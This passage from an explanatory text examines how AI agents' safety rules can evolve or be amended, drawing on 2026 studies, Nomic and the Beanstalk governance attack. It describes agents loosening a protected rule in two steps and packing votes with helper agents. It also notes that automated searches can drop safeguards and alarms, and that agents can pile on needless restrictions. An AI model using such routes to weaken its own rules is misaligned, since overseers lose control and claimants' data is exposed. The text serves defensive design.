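The protected rules sometimes have to change. The company behind one of the two addresses in R2 may close, or a new law may widen what counts as medical data. Some researchers go further and let a program rewrite an agent's safety rules whenever an attack gets through.

### The case for evolving defences

The main argument for letting the rules change is that a good defence depends on the model and the job. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a strict defence may be essential for a weak model but mostly gets in the way of one that already resists attacks. An agent that handles files needs checks on dangerous commands, while one that trades shares needs a record of past trades, because several permitted trades can add up to fraud.

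Their system therefore builds a separate defence for each pairing of model and job. One model writes a candidate defence, which consists of a written policy and code that runs checks outside the agent. A second model looks for rules that would fail if an attacker renamed a file or reworded a request. The system then tests the candidate on both harmless tasks and attacks, and the first model learns from the failures.

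The main test covered five models and three kinds of work. In direct attacks, the user asks for something harmful, and in indirect ones, the instruction is hidden in material the agent reads.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | 40.4% | 83.1% |
| CaMeL | 44.3% | 31.1% | 69.7% |
| Progent, which sets permissions for each task | 14.7% | 6.3% | 56.4% |
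| Evolved for each pairing | 12.6% | 7.4% | 79.8% |

The evolved defences were about as safe as Progent but reduced usefulness by only 3.3 points, compared with 26.7 for Progent. CaMeL's result on direct attacks isn't very informative, since it is designed to stop hidden instructions. The averages obscure a poor result with the model DeepSeek V4-Flash working on files, where 74.3% of direct attacks still succeeded, down from 94.3%.

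Without the second model, the defences did as well or better on the tasks used in the search, but scored 19.5 points lower on new ones. One of these defences protected personal data only if the tool that fetched it had one of two particular names.

The search also removes safeguards. For one model doing telecom work, it dropped a general safety policy that lowered usefulness by 10 points and stopped no attack that the other checks missed. Li and colleagues count this as a strength, and smaller defences sometimes stopped attacks that were not used in the search. But the tests can show a safeguard's value only if they include an attack that the safeguard stops. If no test included an attempt to get a diagnosis out of the insurer, R1 would appear to reduce usefulness without preventing any attacks.

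A related system, Safety Harness Evolution, edits an agent's prompt, rules, safety memory and tool policy. Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SHE*, have a model work out which of the four was responsible for a failure and propose a small repair. With S for the safety score and U for usefulness, the system keeps the repair only if

S(new) > S(old) and U(new) ≥ U(old).

Attacks succeeded 34.6% of the time without a defence, 8.6% with the researchers' initial rules, and 5.5% after evolution. The share of tasks completed under attack rose from 33.5% to 47.6% during evolution. So people supplied most of the protection at the start, and evolution mainly made the agent more useful.

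Such a test would not protect R1, because S is an average. An edit that stops ten kinds of phishing can raise S even if it also lets Outreach read one medical report. A rule like R1 therefore needs its own pass-or-fail check, separate from the score. The second condition is too strict, because it rejects a repair that closes a leak if the repair reduces usefulness at all.

### Constitutions that evolve

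A group of agents can also evolve its shared rules. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, put six agents in two teams on a small grid, where they gathered materials for building projects. After every tenth turn, the game removed the agent that had contributed least. The researchers scored each constitution by

stability = max(0, 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict).

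Four of the six agents always had to go, so the highest possible score was 0.6.

| Constitution | Stability | Productivity | Share of actions spent on communication and other social acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Hand-written: be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved over 30 rounds | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

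The evolved rules were much more specific. The first told agents to deposit materials immediately, while the hand-written rules told them to gather and deposit materials but not when to deposit them or which ones to put first. Agents with the hand-written rules spent most of their turns talking. The prompt for Claude described the game but not the scoring formula. The hand-written and evolved constitutions had the same survival rate and no conflict, so the whole difference in stability came from productivity. The experiment shows that a search can find more productive rules, but not that they are safer.

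Two of the changes would worry an insurer. The hand-written rule never to harm another agent became a rule against aggression "unless attacked". No agent attacked another under the evolved rules, so the runs never tested that exception. The agents also almost stopped communicating, which worked well on the grid. But an alarm is also a message, and raising one didn't improve the score, so a similar search at the insurer could eliminate alarms.

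### What the evolving systems keep fixed

None of these systems lets everything change. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets the most explicit limits. A separate model reviews each finished task and may edit the contents of a few listed files, which hold the safety prompt, lessons from experience, skills, lessons about permissions, and advice on reading a guard model's warnings. The reviewer may not add other kinds of file or change the evaluator, the tools or the code. The researchers retrain the guard model separately.

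| Work | What may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Written policy and checking code | The agent's model, the security requirements, the judges |
| Qu and colleagues | Prompt, rules, safety memory, tool policy | The agent's model, its environment, the scoring |
| Kumar and colleagues | The shared constitution | The game and the scoring formula |
| Cheng and colleagues | Contents of listed files, and the guard's weights | The agent's model, tools, code and evaluator |

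Over 1,024 tasks, 14.0% of SafeCoEvo's outcomes were unsafe, compared with 28.4% for a version that never changed. In new settings with attackers, unsafe outcomes fell from 20% to zero, and completed tasks rose from 2% to 88%. But on 100 unseen tasks that tested safety more generally, the evolving version had 23% unsafe outcomes and the unchanging version had 17%. More training of the guard lowered the evolving version's rate to 17%, only matching the unchanging version.

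SafeCoEvo also had the advantage of feedback from the benchmark after every task on whether the outcome had been unsafe. The insurer gets no such feedback after a letter containing a diagnosis goes out.

Restricting which files can change doesn't restrict what the new text means. The reviewer's instructions forbid lessons that teach an agent to get around a safeguard, but the automatic check covers only each edit's structure. This matters less because the edited files contain only advice and cannot give the agent new authority.

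The two positions are closer than they first seem, because both keep something fixed. Supporters of evolving rules fix the test of success and let the defence change, while supporters of fixed rules fix the permitted effects and let the agents change. The insurer can do both by letting the defence evolve within a fixed limit on permitted effects.

If the search then deletes a useful check, R2 still holds. The disagreement is over whether a good score alone is enough to protect a rule. It isn't enough for R1, because 7.4% of indirect attacks still succeed.

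### A rule is only as fixed as the rule for changing it

The protected rules will need to change too, so someone must have the power to change them. Lawyers have long faced this problem with constitutions. Suppose a constitution says that only a two-thirds vote can change it, and parliament uses such a vote to require unanimity for future amendments. The new rule gets its authority from the old one but contradicts it. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross concluded that a rule cannot validly authorise its own amendment in this way.

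Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, agrees that self-amendment involves a contradiction but rejects Ross's conclusion. Such amendments are common, and lawyers rarely object to them. No higher rule can change a supreme rule, so if it could not be used to change itself, it would be fixed forever. Suber argues that law can function with the paradox but not with permanent rules. Courts typically accept a change even to a rule whose text forbids changing it.

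In software, by contrast, a lock on the firewall's list works whether or not the agents accept it, and the machine's owners can still open it. R2 can therefore be fixed for the agents but changeable by people, without any rule having to authorise its own amendment.

But the insurer has to follow the chain of authority to its end. Suppose a change to R2 needs signatures from two managers, and one administrator can edit the list of managers. That administrator can add two false names and sign for both, so R2 depends on one person, and requiring a third signature wouldn't help. The chain has to end with people whose authority doesn't come from a file that somebody less trusted can edit.

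### The two-step route in Nomic

Nomic, a game Suber invented in 1982, illustrates the problem. Changing the rules is a move in the game. According to the online computing dictionary FOLDOC, rules 101 to 116 start as "immutable" and rules 201 to 213 as "mutable". Players can't amend an immutable rule directly, but they can vote to make it mutable and then amend it.

Even the rule that players must obey the rules can be repealed. A philosopher wrote to Suber that this rule should be truly immutable. Suber replied that being able to amend it was the point, and that players who repeal it "deserve what they get". An insurer can't take that view, because its claimants would suffer if its agents repealed a rule.

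An agent could use the same route to get around a gate that lets agents tighten rules but not loosen them. Suppose a settings file marks R2 as "protected", meaning only a person can loosen it.

1. An agent proposes to mark R2 as "ordinary". The list still contains only a₁ and a₂, so the gate finds no new access and adopts the change.
2. A week later, an agent proposes adding a₃. R2 is now an ordinary rule, so the gate checks only whether the change is useful.

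The first step allows no new action, but it changes who can allow one later. The gate therefore has to compare powers of amendment as well as permitted actions. Let A be the set of permitted actions, and let E(r) be the set of people or agents who can loosen rule r. A change may pass without a person only if

A′ ⊆ A and E′(r) ⊆ E(r) for every protected rule r.

Step 1 fails this test because it adds the agents to E(R2). If the procedure counts votes or signatures, the gate also has to treat lowering the required number as a loosening. It is simpler to keep the protected marks, and the procedure for changing them, where the agents can't write.

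### Three ways to amend the insurer's rules

| Situation | Never change | Agents tighten, people loosen | Agents vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law widens "medical data" (R1) | R1 falls behind the law | Agents can protect the new data at once | Protection depends on the vote |
| The company behind a₁ closes (R2) | Mail through a₁ stops for good | A person approves a replacement | Agents choose the replacement |
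| Prices double, and so do large payments (R3) | The approval queue keeps growing | A person may raise the 5,000-euro limit | Agents can raise their own limit |

A rule that never changes is the easiest to protect and suits a system that will run briefly. Over several years, though, an unchangeable R2 would probably lead the insurer to replace the whole system or send mail by some unofficial route. Either would change R2 in practice, with less scrutiny than a proper amendment.

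The second policy is the one-way tightening used in the runtime Antahkarana. It is the best starting point for the insurer, but its restrictions can pile up. Suppose the gate accepts any tightening that costs at most 2% of the remaining useful work, and the agents make one such change a week. After a year, the share of useful work left could be as low as

0.98⁵² ≈ 0.35.

Every change passed, but nearly two-thirds of the work has stopped. Some of the restrictions may have had no reason behind them, since *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* warns that systems which learn from a single failed run can add rules against failures that never happened. An attacker could also cause needless restrictions by sending suspicious claims until the agents block every claim from an honest garage.

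The insurer can measure each change against the last version a person approved, instead of last week's version. With a 10% limit on the total loss, the sixth change in the example would go to a person. The insurer can also let automatic restrictions lapse after two weeks unless somebody confirms them. A lapse only restores what a person had already approved, but it would be a mistake if the restriction had closed a real leak, so restrictions under R1 should stay until somebody decides.

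The third policy fails when the voters gain from a bad rule, as all five agents would if Outreach could read medical reports. Even requiring unanimity wouldn't help, because the harm falls on claimants, who have no vote. Voting is more reasonable for questions such as how to divide the work, where most of the harm from a bad choice falls on the agents themselves.

Agents can also create more voters. If a change needs two-thirds of the votes, Supervisor and Outreach can't pass one with their two votes out of five. But if they create four helpers that vote with them, they have six votes out of nine. They can dismiss the helpers afterwards and keep the new rule.

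### The Beanstalk attack

Something similar happened in April 2022 to Beanstalk, a finance project on the Ethereum blockchain. Depositors received votes in proportion to their deposits and could use them to change the project's code. An emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority enact a proposal as little as one day after it was submitted.

An attacker submitted a proposal that would hand over Beanstalk's funds, and waited a day. The attacker then borrowed about a billion dollars in flash loans, which need no collateral because the borrower must repay them within the same transaction. Depositing the money gave the attacker more than two-thirds of the votes, enough to pass the proposal, take the funds and repay the loans in that one transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $80 million.

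The attacker did all this through Beanstalk's own voting procedure. The procedure included a one-day delay, but it came too early, when the attacker didn't yet have the votes and the proposal may not have looked dangerous. Once the attacker had a majority, nobody had time to react.

The borrowed majority would have failed if the system had counted only votes that people already held when the proposal was made, or if it had imposed a wait between the vote and the change and required voters to keep their deposits in place throughout. Neither rule would stop an attacker who could afford to buy a majority and wait. Stopping that attacker requires a limit that no majority can override, such as a rule that proposals cannot move depositors' money.

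Although the insurer's agents aren't investors, the same precautions apply to any procedure for loosening a rule, including one run by people. If somebody steals a manager's login and approves a₃ at night, a two-day wait gives a second manager time to cancel it, provided the system notifies that manager through a channel the first login can't control. Emergencies need a faster route, but it should only be able to stop or restrict things, unlike Beanstalk's, which could do anything.

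### Retesting old versions

When the insurer tightens a rule, it has to retest any older version before restoring it, because that version has passed only the looser check.

This matters even if nobody plans to go back, because many self-improving systems use old versions as starting points for new ones. Suppose that in May, Records could pass Outreach a short summary of each medical report. Claims moved quickly, and the May version scored 95. In June the insurer bans such summaries, and later versions score 88. A search for the highest score will now start from the May version and copy the practice that the new rule forbids. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* warns that stale scores can preserve unsafe versions in this way.

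Testing the whole archive after every amendment would take 100,000 runs if there were 200 versions and 500 tests for each. The insurer can instead cancel all the old approvals at once and retest a version only when somebody wants to restore it or build on it. Saved skills and memories need the same treatment, since a new version can load an old one's notes.

The retest matters most for R1, wherever Records has to recognise medical facts itself. For R2, the firewall blocks a removed address anyway, so the retest only shows whether the old version still works.

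Restoring old agents must not also restore old rules. If one backup contains both, restoring the May backup brings back May's version of R1, and the old agents will pass every check. The insurer should store the rules separately and keep at least one older version of the agents that has passed the current tests, because it won't have time to run 500 tests in an emergency.
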